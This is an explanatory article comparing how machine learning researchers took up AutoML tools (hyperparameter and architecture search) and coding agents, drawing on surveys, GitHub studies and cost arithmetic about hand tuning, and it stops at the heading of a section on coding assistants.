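# Uptake of AutoML tools and coding agents by machine learning researchers

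## What do AutoML tools and coding agents do for a researcher?

In machine learning, programs learn a task from examples instead of following rules that a person wrote. Since at least the late 1980s, machine learning researchers have tried to automate parts of their own work. AutoML (automated machine learning) tools are programs that search for good training settings or network designs. Coding agents use a large language model, the technology behind ChatGPT, to write and run code toward a goal set by a person. Most machine learning researchers made little use of AutoML tools, while coding assistants and agents spread through the profession from 2023 to 2026. This contrast bears on whether wide use of a tool among researchers is a sign that research will go faster.

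### One project from idea to paper

In a hypothetical but ordinary small project, a doctoral student has an idea for a new optimizer, the procedure that adjusts a neural network's weights (the numbers it learns) during training. The student wants to know whether it beats the widely used optimizer AdamW, and chooses a test that needs little compute: training ResNet-50, a 50-layer image classifier, on CIFAR-10, a set of 60,000 small images in ten classes.

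The student starts with reading and some algebra, then writes the optimizer, fits it into a training script and fixes the bugs. Next, the student tunes the hyperparameters of both optimizers. These are settings that someone must choose before training starts because they are not learned during training. The best known is the learning rate, which controls how far the weights move at each step. The student then trains the network in full several times with each optimizer, each time from a different random start, compares the results, draws the plots and writes the paper.

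An AutoML tool fits naturally into one step of this sequence, the tuning. It could also redesign the network, but here the student wants to keep the network fixed so that only the optimizer differs. A coding agent could help with almost any step that involves text or code, including summarizing earlier papers, writing the script, fixing bugs, launching runs, plotting, and drafting.

Tuning can determine a paper's result, even though it looks like a chore. *Benchmarking Neural Network Training Algorithms* (2023) describes a test that compared two searches for AdamW's settings, one over a broad range and the other over a narrow range wholly inside it. With the number of trials allowed, the narrow search found markedly better settings on every task in the benchmark, although with enough trials the broad search would have done at least as well. So a student who tunes a new method carefully and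 AdamW carelessly can report an improvement that comes entirely from the difference in tuning.

Careful researchers therefore devote a lot of computing time to this step. *Optimizers for Diffusion Models* (2026) is a real version of the student's project, with diffusion models (networks that generate data by removing noise step by step) in place of the image classifier. It used the same automated search for every optimizer, with 50 or 100 short training runs per dataset, each at a fifth of the full training budget. It then used the best settings in three full-length runs. Tuning and final runs together took about 1,400 hours of graphics-processor time.

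### Searching for settings

Hyperparameter optimization replaces the student's guesses with a programmed search. Franceschi, Donini and colleagues (2024), in *Hyperparameter Optimization in Machine Learning*, define the problem as a minimization:

> minimize f(λ) = M(A(D, λ), V) over all λ in Λ

Here λ is one complete set of hyperparameters, and Λ is the set of all combinations the user allows. A is the training procedure, which takes the training data D and the settings λ and returns a trained model. M measures that model's error on the validation data V, which the student has kept out of training. The goal is to find the settings that produce the network with the fewest mistakes on the validation pictures.

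Separate validation data matter because many hyperparameters exist to keep a model simple, for instance by penalizing large weights. If the search chose weights and hyperparameters together to minimize the penalized training error, it would set the penalty as low as the user allowed, whatever the data, which would defeat the penalty's purpose.

Usually f has no known formula, so the only way to learn its value at some λ is to run a trial, which means training a model with those settings. Franceschi and colleagues put a single trial of ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10 at more than two hours on a modest Amazon cloud machine, and many models take days. Users therefore look for reasonably good settings within a budget rather than the true optimum.

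The simplest automatic method is grid search. The student lists a few values for each hyperparameter, and the program tries every combination. Four hyperparameters with five values each require 625 trials, which would take one machine more than seven weeks at two hours per trial.

Random search tries random combinations of hyperparameters from ranges that the student sets, and stops when the budget runs out. It does well when only a few of the hyperparameters matter, which is common. Franceschi and colleagues work through a case in which three hyperparameters matter and half of each one's range contains good values. Each draw then has a one-in-eight chance of being good on all three, so 23 draws, or about two days of ResNet-50 runs, give a 95% chance of at least one success. Adding ten irrelevant hyperparameters would not change the number of draws needed, whereas each one would multiply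 the size of a grid search.

Bayesian optimization uses the results of finished trials to choose the next one. After each trial, the program updates a statistical model of how error depends on the settings, then picks settings that look promising or for which the model's predictions are still very uncertain. It typically needs far fewer trials than grid or random search, but the trials are harder to run in parallel because each choice depends on earlier results. DeepMind used this method to tune AlphaGo, the program that defeated the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, and raised its win rate against its earlier configuration from 50% to 66.5%. Modern tools often add early stopping, which ends a trial if its first results look poor.

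### Searching for a network design

Neural architecture search applies the same idea to the structure of the network, including the number of layers, the operation each one performs, and how they connect. White, Safari and colleagues (2023), in *Neural Architecture Search*, define it almost exactly as above, but with a design in place of λ and a set of permitted designs in place of Λ. The program looks for the design with the best validation result within a limit on time or computation. Some researchers therefore class it as a branch of hyperparameter optimization.

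The methods often differ considerably, though, because there can be so many possible designs. Common search spaces contain from a few thousand designs to more than 10^20. Training each candidate from scratch is infeasible at that scale, so many methods let similar designs share weights. Users who want a new kind of design are unlikely to find it in a small space of hand-picked choices, so they may need a large space built from basic parts, which takes longer to search.

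White and colleagues use "AutoML" to mean automating every step from cleaning the data to choosing the settings and design. Some tools also choose the model and the data preparation.

All of these methods need much the same input from the user: a list of settings with their permitted values, a score, and a compute budget in hours, trials or money. With Optuna, the open-source library behind the diffusion-model comparison, the user writes a function that takes in hyperparameters and returns a validation score, and the library calls that function once per trial (*Optuna*, 2019). The student must therefore have a working training script before using the tool. It then returns the best combination it finds among those the student thought to allow.

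### From completion to agents

Early language-model tools for code did much less than today's agents. GitHub launched Copilot in June 2021 as a tool that suggests whole lines or functions as the programmer types (GitHub, 2021). *Echoes of AI* (2025) counts completion tools as the first generation, chat tools as the second and agents as the third. With chat, which arrived with ChatGPT, a researcher can ask for a function in plain English and paste the answer into a script. Completion and chat tools are both coding assistants. They suggest or write code, and a person runs it, sees what breaks and decides what to try next.

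A coding agent takes over that last part. *Agentic Much?* (Robbes, Matricon and colleagues, 2026) defines one as a language model running in a loop, with access to tools, that aims to complete a given goal. Suppose the student types "add my optimizer to this training script and make the tests pass." The surrounding program sends this to the language model. The model's reply may contain tool calls, such as a request to open a file, edit it or run a command. The program carries these out, asking the student's permission first if configured to, and sends the results back to the model. If a test fails, the model uses the error message to make its next edit. The cycle repeats until the model signals that the task is complete.

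Products of this kind reached ordinary programmers in 2025. Anthropic, one of the companies that train the most capable general models, sells Claude Code. OpenAI released Codex on 16 May 2025, and its *Introducing Codex* (2025) describes an agent that can work on many tasks in parallel. *Agentic Education* (2026) describes the programmer's role as moving "from driver to reviewer." It also notes that the categories are merging, since Copilot now has an agent mode. This makes surveys from different years harder to compare, because "I use Copilot" meant something different in 2022 than it does in 2026.

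The user of an agent gives it an instruction and a code base to work in, then reviews the result as closely as they choose. Huang, Reyna and colleagues (2025), in *Professional Software Developers Don't Vibe, They Control*, watched 13 experienced developers work with agents and surveyed 99 more. Nine of the 13, all working in their own area of expertise, checked every change the agent made. Three who were working in unfamiliar areas let the agent lead the implementation but closely monitored its decisions and the program's behavior. The survey respondents reported changing the agent's code about half the time. They were probably favorable to agents, since the invitations went to people active around AI projects on GitHub. Vendors have since loosened the supervision of individual steps. According to Anthropic's *How Claude Code works*, current versions of Claude Code start by default in a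 mode where an automatic classifier, rather than the user, screens most actions.

A user can also give an agent a score and budget much like AutoML's. Anthropic's *Loop engineering* describes a command that sets a target, such as a score of at least 90 on a test of web-page quality, and a cap of five tries. The agent works until it reaches either one. The user no longer has to list the settings, because an agent can edit any code it has access to, including lines nobody thought of as a setting, whereas an AutoML tool picks from options that a person wrote down beforehand.

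### Who counts as a researcher

Surveys about these tools often mix three groups of people. Researchers look for new methods and findings, like the student above. Engineers build models and turn them into working systems; *We Have No Idea How Models will Behave in Production until Production* (2024) distinguishes machine learning engineers from typical data scientists because the engineers deploy and maintain models. Data scientists mostly apply known techniques to an organization's questions. Their tasks include solving business problems such as budgeting, staffing and marketing decisions, according to *Data Scientists* in O*NET OnLine, the US government's occupational database.

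A data scientist and a research student can get very different value from the same tool. The data scientist may want a decent model of customer records by Friday and not care how the program found it. The student needs a fair comparison between two optimizers and has to defend the tuning to reviewers. If a survey of "machine learning practitioners" pools the two groups, its average may not describe either.

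Job titles are of limited help in identifying researchers. Cao, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Job Titles*, analyzed 36,081 job advertisements and found differences between the occupations, with some advertisements focused on developing models and others on reporting data or deploying AI systems. But 98% of the advertisements were for internships. The occupations overlap more in senior jobs, especially at the leading AI companies. Piskala (2026), in *The AI Roles Continuum*, notes that Anthropic gives all its technical staff one title, and that some "research scientists" at Meta mainly write software. Whether someone has recently written a research paper is a better test than their job title, but few surveys include that question.

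### Four measures of uptake

"Uptake" can mean at least four things: how many people have ever used a tool, how many use it regularly, how much of their work they do with it, and how much money or computing time they spend on it.

Uptake figures vary widely depending on whether they measure occasional use, daily use or the share of work done by AI. Stack Overflow's *Agents on a leash* (2026) reports that, in an April 2026 survey, 28% of academic researchers (of any discipline, not only machine learning) used AI agents daily, while 49% used them at least occasionally. The market-research firm SlashData reports that 49% of developers use AI to generate code, and that fewer than half of those let it do most of the work.

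Each measure also has its own weaknesses. Our World in Data's *Share of professional software developers using AI tools* (2026) warns that Stack Overflow's annual survey changed both its question about AI tools and its way of identifying professional developers between 2025 and 2026, and that its respondents choose whether to take part. Robbes and colleagues instead look for traces that agents leave in public code, such as instruction files or a credit line on a change, but completion tools leave no such traces, and users can turn off the agents' credit lines. Spending is the easiest to count, but a large bill may only mean that the tool is expensive to run.

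An invented laboratory shows how far the four can disagree. It has 20 researchers and spends $1 million a year on computing and software.

| Measure | Hyperparameter search tool | Coding agent |
|---|---|---|
| Have ever used it | 16 of 20 (80%) | 14 of 20 (70%) |
| Use it every week | 3 of 20 (15%) | 12 of 20 (60%) |
| Share of working hours on tasks done with it | 4% | 35% |
| Share of the $1 million | 30% | 3% |

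Most people in this laboratory tried the search tool once, on a course or for a single paper, and went back to tuning by hand. Three people run big searches that fill the processors over nights and weekends, so the tool uses much of the budget but very little staff time. The 12 regular users of the agent pay $200 a month each, or $28,800 a year in all, and have it open for a third of the day or more. The search tool leads in the top and bottom rows of the table, while the middle rows show that the agent has four times as many regular users and nearly nine times as many hours of use.

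## How many machine learning researchers used AutoML?

The best figures on researchers date from 2020. *Survey of machine-learning experimental methods at NeurIPS2019 and ICLR2020* (Bouthillier and Varoquaux, 2020) asked researchers with papers at these two leading conferences how they had run their experiments. Machine learning researchers publish mainly at conferences, so this was a fair way to reach people who do research, whatever their job titles. The response rate was 35.6% for NeurIPS and 48.6% for ICLR, according to a summary by Varoquaux.

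Most of the papers with experiments involved some hyperparameter tuning. Almost half of those that tuned did it by hand, and most of the others used grid search. Few used more advanced methods, such as Bayesian optimization. The survey found that only 7% of NeurIPS papers and 6% of ICLR papers used anything beyond manual tuning, grid search and random search. This finding helped to inspire a 2020 competition between programs that tune hyperparameters, described in *Bayesian Optimization is Superior to Random Search for Machine Learning Hyperparameter Tuning* (Turner, Eriksson and colleagues, 2021). Turner and colleagues wanted to show researchers that such programs beat grid and random search.

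| | NeurIPS 2019 | ICLR 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Response rate | 35.6% | 48.6% |
| Papers that tuned hyperparameters | 80% | 88% |
| Papers that used any programmed search, grid search included | over 40% | over 44% |
| Papers that used a method beyond grid and random search | 7% | 6% |

The third row is an inference. If almost half of the tuning was manual, then slightly more than half was programmed, and half of 80% is 40%. This assumes that the two conferences had a similar split between manual and programmed tuning. The bottom row is slightly ambiguous because the 7% and 6% could be shares of all the papers or only of those that tuned. In the second case, the share of all papers would fall to between 5% and 6%.

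### Does grid search count?

The answer to "how many researchers automated their tuning?" is therefore either nearly half or about one in fifteen, depending mostly on grid search. (Random search accounts for some of the gap, but the summary's wording leaves room for at most about one paper in five.)

Grid search is a programmed search, so it counts as hyperparameter optimization, but it doesn't require an AutoML tool. The student with the new optimizer could write it as nested loops, one per hyperparameter, and leave them running overnight instead of starting each run by hand. The student would still have picked every value in advance, and a bad result in the first trial wouldn't change which values were tried later.

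The lower figure seems better for a comparison with coding agents, because it comes closer to counting people who took up a new kind of software. It is still a proxy, because the survey asked about methods, and someone can run a plain random search through a library like Optuna. The share of papers that used some kind of AutoML tool was therefore probably higher than 7%, though it is unclear by how much.

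The searches were also small. Varoquaux reports that authors typically tuned three to five hyperparameters and trained fewer than 50 models to do so. With fewer than 50 trials, a full grid over three hyperparameters can test only three values of each (27 trials), because four values of each would take 64. A full grid over five hyperparameters can test only two values of each. Such a grid can show whether a learning rate of 0.1 beats one of 0.001, but not much about the range in between. Random search often works better with so few trials, as in the worked example from Franceschi and colleagues.

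Authors usually tuned their baselines, the older methods (about four in a typical paper) against which they compared the new one. This is reassuring because uneven tuning can easily produce a false improvement, but the survey can't show whether the baselines got as much care as the new method. Varoquaux thinks so few trials bias the results.

### How far to trust the survey

More than half of the authors at each conference did not respond to the survey. People who care about experimental method may have been more willing to respond, in which case the survey would overstate the use of advanced search. It could also understate it, but even if non-respondents used advanced methods twice as often as respondents, the overall share would be about 12% at NeurIPS and 9% at ICLR, still a small minority. The results were also nearly the same at both conferences, despite quite different response rates.

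A more serious limit is that the figures describe papers, while uptake usually refers to the share of researchers who use a tool. A researcher who used Bayesian optimization for one project and tuned the next by hand would be counted as a non-user if the survey included only the paper from the second. So the share of researchers who had ever tried an advanced method must have been higher than 7%, perhaps much higher.

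For a smaller study, *Practitioner Motives to Select Hyperparameter Optimization Methods*, Hasebrook, Morsbach and colleagues (2022) interviewed 20 machine learning experts, 14 of them academics, and then surveyed 71 people online about which methods they had used and for what purpose. They wanted to explain why practitioners so often choose manual tuning or grid search over Bayesian optimization, not to measure how many do. Their sample would also be a poor basis for a count. They recruited participants by email and on social media, and people who volunteer for a questionnaire about hyperparameter optimization are probably more interested in it than most of their colleagues.

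### Engineers and data scientists

Surveys of wider groups have found much higher adoption. *AutoML Adoption in ML Software* (van der Blom, Serban and colleagues, 2021) analyzed 307 answers from people on teams that build software with machine learning. Asked how far their team had automated its choice of models and hyperparameters, 8% said completely, 26% mostly, 35% partially and 31% not at all. Research laboratories reported the highest adoption of any type of organization, just ahead of technology companies.

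The share of teams that had adopted automation at least in part, 69%, is far above the author survey's 6% and 7%, but the two questions measure different things. A team could truthfully answer "partially" if one member had once run a grid search on one model. The question covered the choice of model as well as its settings, and each person answered for the whole team. The 8% of teams that had automated completely is closer to the author survey's figures, though that may be a coincidence.

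In van der Blom and colleagues' survey, teams with more than two years of experience had adopted AutoML more than newer teams had, even though its makers often present it as a way for beginners to do machine learning without an expert. An academic they interviewed suggested that this may be because it takes experience to judge how long a search can run before it overfits by picking settings that suit the validation data only by chance.

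Kaggle, a Google-owned site best known for its machine learning competitions, has surveyed far more people. Kaggle's *State of Data Science and Machine Learning 2019* (2019) drew on 19,717 responses. The survey asked about automated tools by type, and Business Over Broadway's *Top Machine Learning Algorithms, Frameworks, Tools and Products Used by Data Scientists* tabulated the answers:

| Automated tool | Share of respondents, 2019 |
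|---|---|
| None | 53% |
| Model selection | 22% |
| Data augmentation (making altered copies of training examples) | 12% |
| Hyperparameter tuning | 12% |
| Choosing or building input features | 10% |
| Full pipelines | 8% |

So nearly half used some kind of automation, but only about one in eight automated the tuning.

Most of these people were probably not researchers. Kaggle's members include many students and hobbyists, and 21% of the respondents were working data scientists. More than three-quarters of those data scientists said that analyzing and understanding data was a common part of their job. The respondents' methods also suggest that most were not researchers. Business Over Broadway found that 69% regularly used linear or logistic regression, decades-old statistical techniques, while 6% used transformers, the type of network that already dominated language research by 2019. An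 AutoML product can do the whole job for someone fitting a regression to sales records, but rarely for a researcher whose model is new.

In later Kaggle surveys, use of Google Cloud AutoML, a paid service that builds models from a customer's data, nearly doubled between 2018 and 2019, though from a low base. Kaggle's *State of Machine Learning and Data Science 2021* (2021), based on over 25,000 responses, reports that the service was still the most popular product of its type and that its use had grown steadily. Kaggle's presentation of its next survey (2022), which had 23,997 respondents, has slides on transformers and specialized chips but none on AutoML.

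### Counting projects and users of the tools

AutoML use can also be measured from code, which avoids relying on what people remember or choose to report. For *An Empirical Study on the Usage of Automated Machine Learning Tools* (2022), Majidi, Openja and colleagues started with 57 open-source tools and searched GitHub for Python files that import them. They excluded copies of other projects and projects with words like "assignment" or "tutorial" in their names, which left 21,981 projects as of December 2021.

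Optuna had the most function calls (34,916 in 3,140 projects), but the older library Hyperopt appeared in more projects (4,432). The ten leading tools accounted for 68% of all calls.

Majidi and colleagues also sorted the calls by stage of work. Hyperparameter optimization came first with 40.9%, and model training came second with 11.5%. The 40.9% figure is a plain average over the ten leading tools, so a little-used data-labeling tool counts as much as Optuna. Weighting each tool by its number of calls would raise hyperparameter optimization's share to about half.

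The study found nearly 22,000 projects that use AutoML, but it collected no projects that don't, so it can't show what share of all machine learning projects use it. Three-quarters of the projects it found were less than five months old, with fewer than 65 changes to their code. No doubt some were research code for a paper and others were weekend experiments.

*Assessing the Use of AutoML for Data-Driven Software Engineering* (Calefato, Quaranta and colleagues, 2023) has the same problem, but it surveyed people instead of projects. The researchers recruited engineers with experience of AutoML through social media and personal contacts, and received 51 answers. They excluded six people who had heard of AutoML but never used it. Of the remaining 45, 33% used it regularly, 51% on selected projects and 16% at least in internal projects. These percentages describe only people who had already used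 AutoML, not engineers in general. Seven of the 45 called themselves researchers, and respondents could choose more than one role.

The survey is more useful for showing how people used the tools. None of the 45 let AutoML run without human involvement. About half chose the methods and parameters themselves before starting it, and most of the others either approved the system's choices or could step in at any time.

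Calefato and colleagues also tested how well 12 AutoML products could judge whether programmers' comments were positive, negative or neutral, a task from software engineering research. On GitHub comments, the two best products scored 0.92 and 0.91 out of 1, level with classifiers that researchers had built for the task, which scored about 0.92. The worst product scored 0.58, so a researcher's opinion of AutoML might well have depended on which product they tried.

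### Newer evidence

Nobody appears to have asked conference authors the same questions since the 2020 survey, so its figure is still the best available for machine learning researchers. The survey is six years old and predates several generations of models.

The closest thing to an update comes from a neighboring field. *Deep Configuration Performance Learning* (2024) reviews 99 papers in which software engineers used neural networks to predict how a program's settings affect its speed and other performance measures. In 63 of the papers, the researchers tuned their networks by hand. They used grid search in around a quarter of the papers and random search in one. This is limited evidence about machine learning researchers today, because these researchers were applying deep learning to another subject and a review published in 2024 mostly covers work done some years earlier.

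Use among machine learning researchers could have gone up since 2020, as the libraries have matured, and the 2026 comparison of optimizers for diffusion models shows that some careful teams now routinely use automatic search. It could also have gone down wherever models have become so large that even 20 trials take too much computing power. Without a new survey, there's no way to tell which effect has been stronger. The 2020 result worried the people who build these tools. *Improved Deep Learning Workflows Through Hyperparameter Optimization with Oríon*, from the Quebec AI institute Mila, reports that the institute asked its own researchers why they avoided such tools, and they cited complicated software, mistrust and a shortage of computing power.

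### Using a network that someone else's search found

All of these figures count people who run a search. Far more people may use the results, especially in neural architecture search.

Few ran architecture searches themselves. In a second survey by van der Blom and colleagues, with 67 responses, automated design of models was clearly less common than automated tuning. One engineer they interviewed said that searching the full range of designs would cost too much, so designing by hand was more practical. In the GitHub study, AutoKeras, the best-known architecture search tool among the top ten, appeared in 550 projects, against 4,432 for the tuning tool Hyperopt.

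Researchers can use a network found by architecture search without running a search themselves, so figures on who runs searches are a poor measure of how many use the results. EfficientNet, a family of image classifiers, is an example. In 2019 Mingxing Tan and Quoc Le of Google found a small network, EfficientNet-B0, with a search that favored accurate designs that needed little computation. They then made seven larger versions using a fixed rule, with proportions chosen by a small grid search, that made the network deeper and wider and let it take in larger images. The standard libraries Keras and torchvision now include the whole family with pretrained weights, and a programmer can load any of the networks with one line of code.

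Suppose the student from the earlier example swaps ResNet-50 for EfficientNet-B0. The student now depends on a large automated search, but would correctly answer "no" if a survey asked about running one. If one team runs a search and a thousand others download the network, all of them have used the result, but only about 0.1% have run a search. This happens because the search takes a lot of computation but needs doing only once, and the finished design is a short description that anyone can copy for free. The design also tends to work on images other than those used in the search.

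Tuned hyperparameters are harder to share than architectures. A good learning rate depends on the network, the data and the optimizer, so a value that worked for one project may be poor for the next. Many researchers start from the settings in a published paper or a library's defaults. But the student's optimizer is new, so no one has published settings for it, and someone has to search for them. Low use of architecture search is therefore a poor measure of how much the field gained from it. For tuning, the number of people who run the search is a better measure, because much of the benefit stays with the project that ran the trials.

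## Why did many researchers keep tuning by hand?

Most people who tune by hand seem to know that a program could do it for them. Kannengießer, Hasebrook and colleagues (2025) surveyed 49 practitioners for *Practitioner Motives to Use Different Hyperparameter Optimization Methods* and found that most had used at least three tuning methods, while about 15% had used only one. Manual tuning was still the most common method, followed by grid search, and academics relied on both more than people in industry did.

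This final version of the study by Hasebrook and colleagues keeps the 20 interviews but counts only the 49 people who finished the questionnaire, out of the 166 who began it. Of the 49, 27 were academics. Each interviewee described one past project, and 12 of the 20 were doctoral students. Because there were so few volunteers, the survey percentages are rough, and the interviews are better evidence of what the reasons were than of how common each one was.

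### Reasons that researchers gave

Over 95% of the people surveyed wanted a model that performed better, 75% wanted to save computation, 75% wanted to save themselves effort, and 67% wanted to understand the model. Understanding was the only goal that people linked much more strongly to manual tuning than to programmed search.

When a researcher changes a setting by hand and watches the result, each run tests a guess about how the network behaves. A student testing a new optimizer might see the error jumping around, lower the learning rate, watch the error settle, and conclude that the optimizer takes larger steps than expected. A search tool might find a better learning rate without the student understanding why it was better.

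Hand tuning is most useful when the model is new, as it often is in research. One academic had altered a standard network design and tuned it by hand because the team didn't know what problems to expect. A bug in new code can look like a bad setting, and a person watching one run at a time is more likely to notice the difference than a program that records only a final score.

Researchers also tuned by hand because they were short of computing power. Three scientists told Kannengießer and colleagues that they could predict the effect of a setting well enough to skip many of the runs a search would need. Another tuned by hand to avoid arguing with colleagues over shared machines. Mila's own researchers had complained of the same shortage when asked, though Mila doesn't report how many answered. Mila accepts that hand tuning is efficient on a small computing budget, because people reuse what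 they learned from similar models. It develops a tuning tool, Oríon, so it had little reason to exaggerate the merits of tuning by hand.

Setting up a search tool takes work, because the user has to wrap the training code and write scripts to run it on a cluster. Some participants said they would use whatever tool was already installed, regardless of how good its results were. In the survey, people gave the most weight to how easy a tool was to use and how many combinations of settings there were, just ahead of the available computing power and whether a tool was ready to run. They thought grid search and random search saved the most effort and manual tuning saved little. So the wish to save effort doesn't explain hand tuning well, although some interviewees did tune by hand to avoid the setup.

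Some reasons were social. Two academics said they used grid search because Bayesian optimization was so uncommon in their fields that they would have had to explain it in papers about something else. Others used whatever their lab used. Survey participants rated these influences below the technical ones, and academics reported choosing a method to suit an audience only half as often as people in industry did. But people may not notice, or like to admit, how much they copy their colleagues.

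### People who had tried AutoML

In *Whither AutoML?*, Xin, Wu and colleagues (2021) interviewed 16 people who had used AutoML at work. The tools often chose the model as well as its settings. Six of the interviewees, including two at universities, had done machine learning research or used machine learning for scientific discovery.

These six complained mostly about computation and unusual tasks. A biomedical researcher with limited machines had to remove slow steps from the search. A neuroscientist whose data had 18 million columns kept running out of memory. An engineer at a social network, who also had a research background, switched to manual work whenever a task was unusual and used AutoML only to get a score to beat. They also saw benefits. The biomedical researcher said the tool had found models that the researcher would never have tried and that beat the usual choices.

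Business users had to justify their models to other people. A product manager working on fraud detection at a large retailer found it almost impossible to explain to business colleagues how the model evaluated a transaction. A data scientist at a small healthcare company gave up on AutoML after failing to reproduce, outside the tool, the 94% accuracy it had reported. A supply-chain planning manager with no training in machine learning was much happier with AutoML, because it let them use machine learning without bringing in several teams of consultants.

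Three of the six people with a research background were among those who went back to fully manual work on important projects because they wanted more control.

Sun, Song and colleagues (2023), in *AutoML in The Wild*, interviewed 19 more users in 2022, three of them in academic research and most of the rest in companies. The main obstacles were that users couldn't adapt the tools enough, couldn't see how they worked, and worried about privacy. Privacy isn't among the 14 circumstances that Kannengießer and colleagues identified, perhaps because researchers often work with public datasets while companies hold their customers' records. But two of the university participants in Sun and colleagues' study also took steps against data leaks. Opacity remains a common complaint about search algorithms, and *HyPockeTuner* (2026), which describes a tuning tool for phones, lists it as a problem.

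Xin et al. and Sun et al. interviewed only people who had used AutoML, so their findings help explain why users limited their use of it or gave it up, but not why so many researchers never started using it.

### What 60 random trials cost

Simple arithmetic shows when the complaint about computing power is reasonable. In random search, each draw has a 5% chance of landing in the best 5% of settings, so it has a 95% chance of missing them. The chance that at least one of 60 draws lands there is

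> 1 − 0.95^60 ≈ 0.954

or about 95%, however many hyperparameters there are. This doesn't guarantee a score within 5% of the best possible one. If the researcher chose poor ranges, even the top 5% of settings may be bad.

To compare the search with hand tuning, assume that a graphics processor costs $2 an hour and that a researcher tuning by hand would stop after 15 trials. Each of those trials takes ten minutes of the researcher's attention, or 2.5 hours for all 15. Setting up the search takes one hour for someone who already knows the tool, so the search saves the researcher 1.5 hours but runs 45 more trials.

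| | Ten-minute run | Two-day run |
|---|---|---|
| Time for 60 random trials on one processor | 10 hours | 120 days |
| Cost of 60 random trials | $20 | $5,760 |
| Cost of 15 trials by hand | $5 | $1,440 |
| Researcher's time saved by searching | 1.5 hours | 1.5 hours |
| Extra computing cost per hour saved | $10 | $2,880 |

When each run takes ten minutes, the search finishes overnight and costs little compared with the value of the time it saves, but when each run takes two days, it costs far more than the researcher's time is worth. The student's ResNet-50 runs take about two hours each, and the search costs $120 for every hour it saves. A company might happily pay that, but a doctoral student probably wouldn't.

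If a beginner needs a full eight-hour day to learn the tool and get it running, the search takes 5.5 more hours of their time than hand tuning would, however long the runs are. They would spend most of this setup time on their first project, but someone who expects to tune only one or two models has little reason to spend it.

The example favors hand tuning by assuming that 15 trials by hand do as well as 60 random ones. Fifteen random trials would have only a 54% chance of reaching the top 5%, so the researcher needs real skill to match the longer search. The example also overstates how long search takes, because few people would run 60 full two-day trials. Trials at a fifth of the full length, like those in the comparison of optimizers for diffusion models, would cut the 120 days to 24, and early stopping could cut it further. A lab with 60 idle processors could finish the full search in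 two days, whereas 15 trials by hand, one after another, would take a month.

### How good are people at tuning?

*Black Magic in Deep Learning* (Anand, Wang and colleagues, 2020) tested tuning skill directly. In the study, 31 people each had up to 120 minutes to tune the same small image classifier on the same ten-class task. Everyone had the same type of processor and the same random seed, so only the settings differed. Participants could change 15 hyperparameters, watch the training and stop a bad run early. The researchers then trained each person's final choice ten times and measured its accuracy on 500 new images.

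People with more deep learning experience tended to reach higher accuracy and need fewer tries. The rank correlation between months of experience and final accuracy was 0.60, where 1 would mean that the two rankings matched exactly. Most experienced participants started from the default values and adjusted from there, while novices tended to change optional settings straight away and often said they were guessing. The threshold for an "expert" was low, at just over nine months of experience.

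So tuning is a skill, but the experiment can't show whether skilled people beat a program, because nobody ran an AutoML tool on the same task. Anand and colleagues did try 320 random settings, which averaged 41.8% accuracy, against 55.9% for the participants' final choices. But that average understates how well random search would do, because random search keeps its best trial. The participants tried about 15 settings each, and the best of 15 random draws beats about 94% of random settings on average. The participants were also at a disadvantage, because they didn't know which network or dataset they were working with and so couldn't use the detailed knowledge that researchers usually have of their own models.

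Lee (2020), in *Demystifying a Dark Art*, studied what people did in practice, using 475,297 runs that 295 users had uploaded to OpenML, a site for sharing machine learning experiments. Lee grouped the runs into sequences, each one user's attempts at one task, and classified most of them by their timing. Long or irregular gaps between runs suggested a person making changes, while short, regular gaps suggested a program working through a list. Another 168 sequences were a mixture of the two.

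| | Manual | Automated |
|---|---|---|
| Number of sequences | 2,181 | 208 |
| Average improvement over the first run | 6.6% | 7.1% |
| Share of runs that came after the best one | 31% | 47% |
| Average number of runs after the best one | 1 | 1,026 |

The improvement is in AUC, which measures how well a model tells classes apart. The difference between 6.6% and 7.1% could easily be chance, yet the manual sequences were less than 0.2% as long on average. However, the best score from automated and mixed sequences was about 3% higher than the best from manual ones on the same task.

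Lee counts the runs after the best one as wasted and concludes that people who tune by hand are more efficient, but the gap between 31% and 47% may reflect the length of the sequences more than skill. If runs came in random order, the best one would be equally likely to come anywhere in the sequence. On average, nearly half of a long sequence would come after it, but only a third of a sequence of three runs. Lee's figures imply that manual sequences averaged a few runs, so chance alone would produce percentages close to these.

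Manual users achieved a similar improvement in far fewer runs. This is better evidence for working by hand, though much of the improvement may not have come from tuning. In 45% of manual runs, the user switched to a different kind of model, while 93% of automated runs changed only the model's hyperparameters. A person can often see after a few runs that one model suits the data better than another, whereas a program may spend a thousand runs tuning a poor one. Lee therefore suggests searching roughly over models and data preparation first, then tuning the most promising combinations in detail.

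These results may not carry over well to research on neural networks. OpenML's users include students, and the most popular models were traditional ones such as random forests, which often train in seconds. At that speed, a 3% better score may be well worth a thousand wasted runs, but wasting that many would be impractical if each run took two days.

### The case against hand tuning

Advocates of AutoML reply that hand tuning can harm research even when it suits the researcher. Hasebrook and colleagues argue that hand tuning often produces worse models, is impossible to replicate, and can skew comparisons between methods. Two of the group, Frank Hutter and Marius Lindauer, are developers of the search tool SMAC3.

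The evidence on whether hand tuning produces worse models is mixed. Lee's 3% gap supports the advocates, at least for traditional models. Hasebrook and colleagues also cite several cases in which advanced search beat hand tuning, and they know of no hard evidence of the reverse. But a search can win by using many more trials, which researchers said they didn't have the resources to run. Participants in the final survey saw little difference in how much the methods improved performance, although people who tune by hand can't easily tell what improvements they missed.

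Although nobody can repeat a search guided by intuition, readers can rerun the final settings if researchers publish them, as Anand and colleagues recommend.

The studies give much more support to the worry about unfair comparisons. In Anand and colleagues' experiment, even experts tuning the same network got results up to 5 percentage points apart, which suggests how large a false improvement uneven tuning could produce. Anand and colleagues also cite earlier work in which several new models for language and image generation did no better than existing ones once researchers had tuned them all properly. Uneven tuning can happen without dishonesty. A researcher who has spent months with a new method knows which settings suit it, and may spend only an afternoon tuning the baseline. Although Mila speaks favorably of hand tuning on small budgets, it advises against tuning baselines by hand.

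A search tool doesn't guarantee a fair comparison, because a person still sets the ranges, and these accounted for the whole difference between the two AdamW searches described earlier. Anand and colleagues ask researchers to tune the baseline and the new method with equal effort. A tool makes this easier to do and to demonstrate, since researchers can report the ranges and the number of trials for each method.

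But the researcher pays for those trials, and mostly readers benefit. Sixty two-hour trials on AdamW would cost the student $240, and any change in the result would probably make the new optimizer look less impressive.

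## How fast did coding assistants and agents spread?

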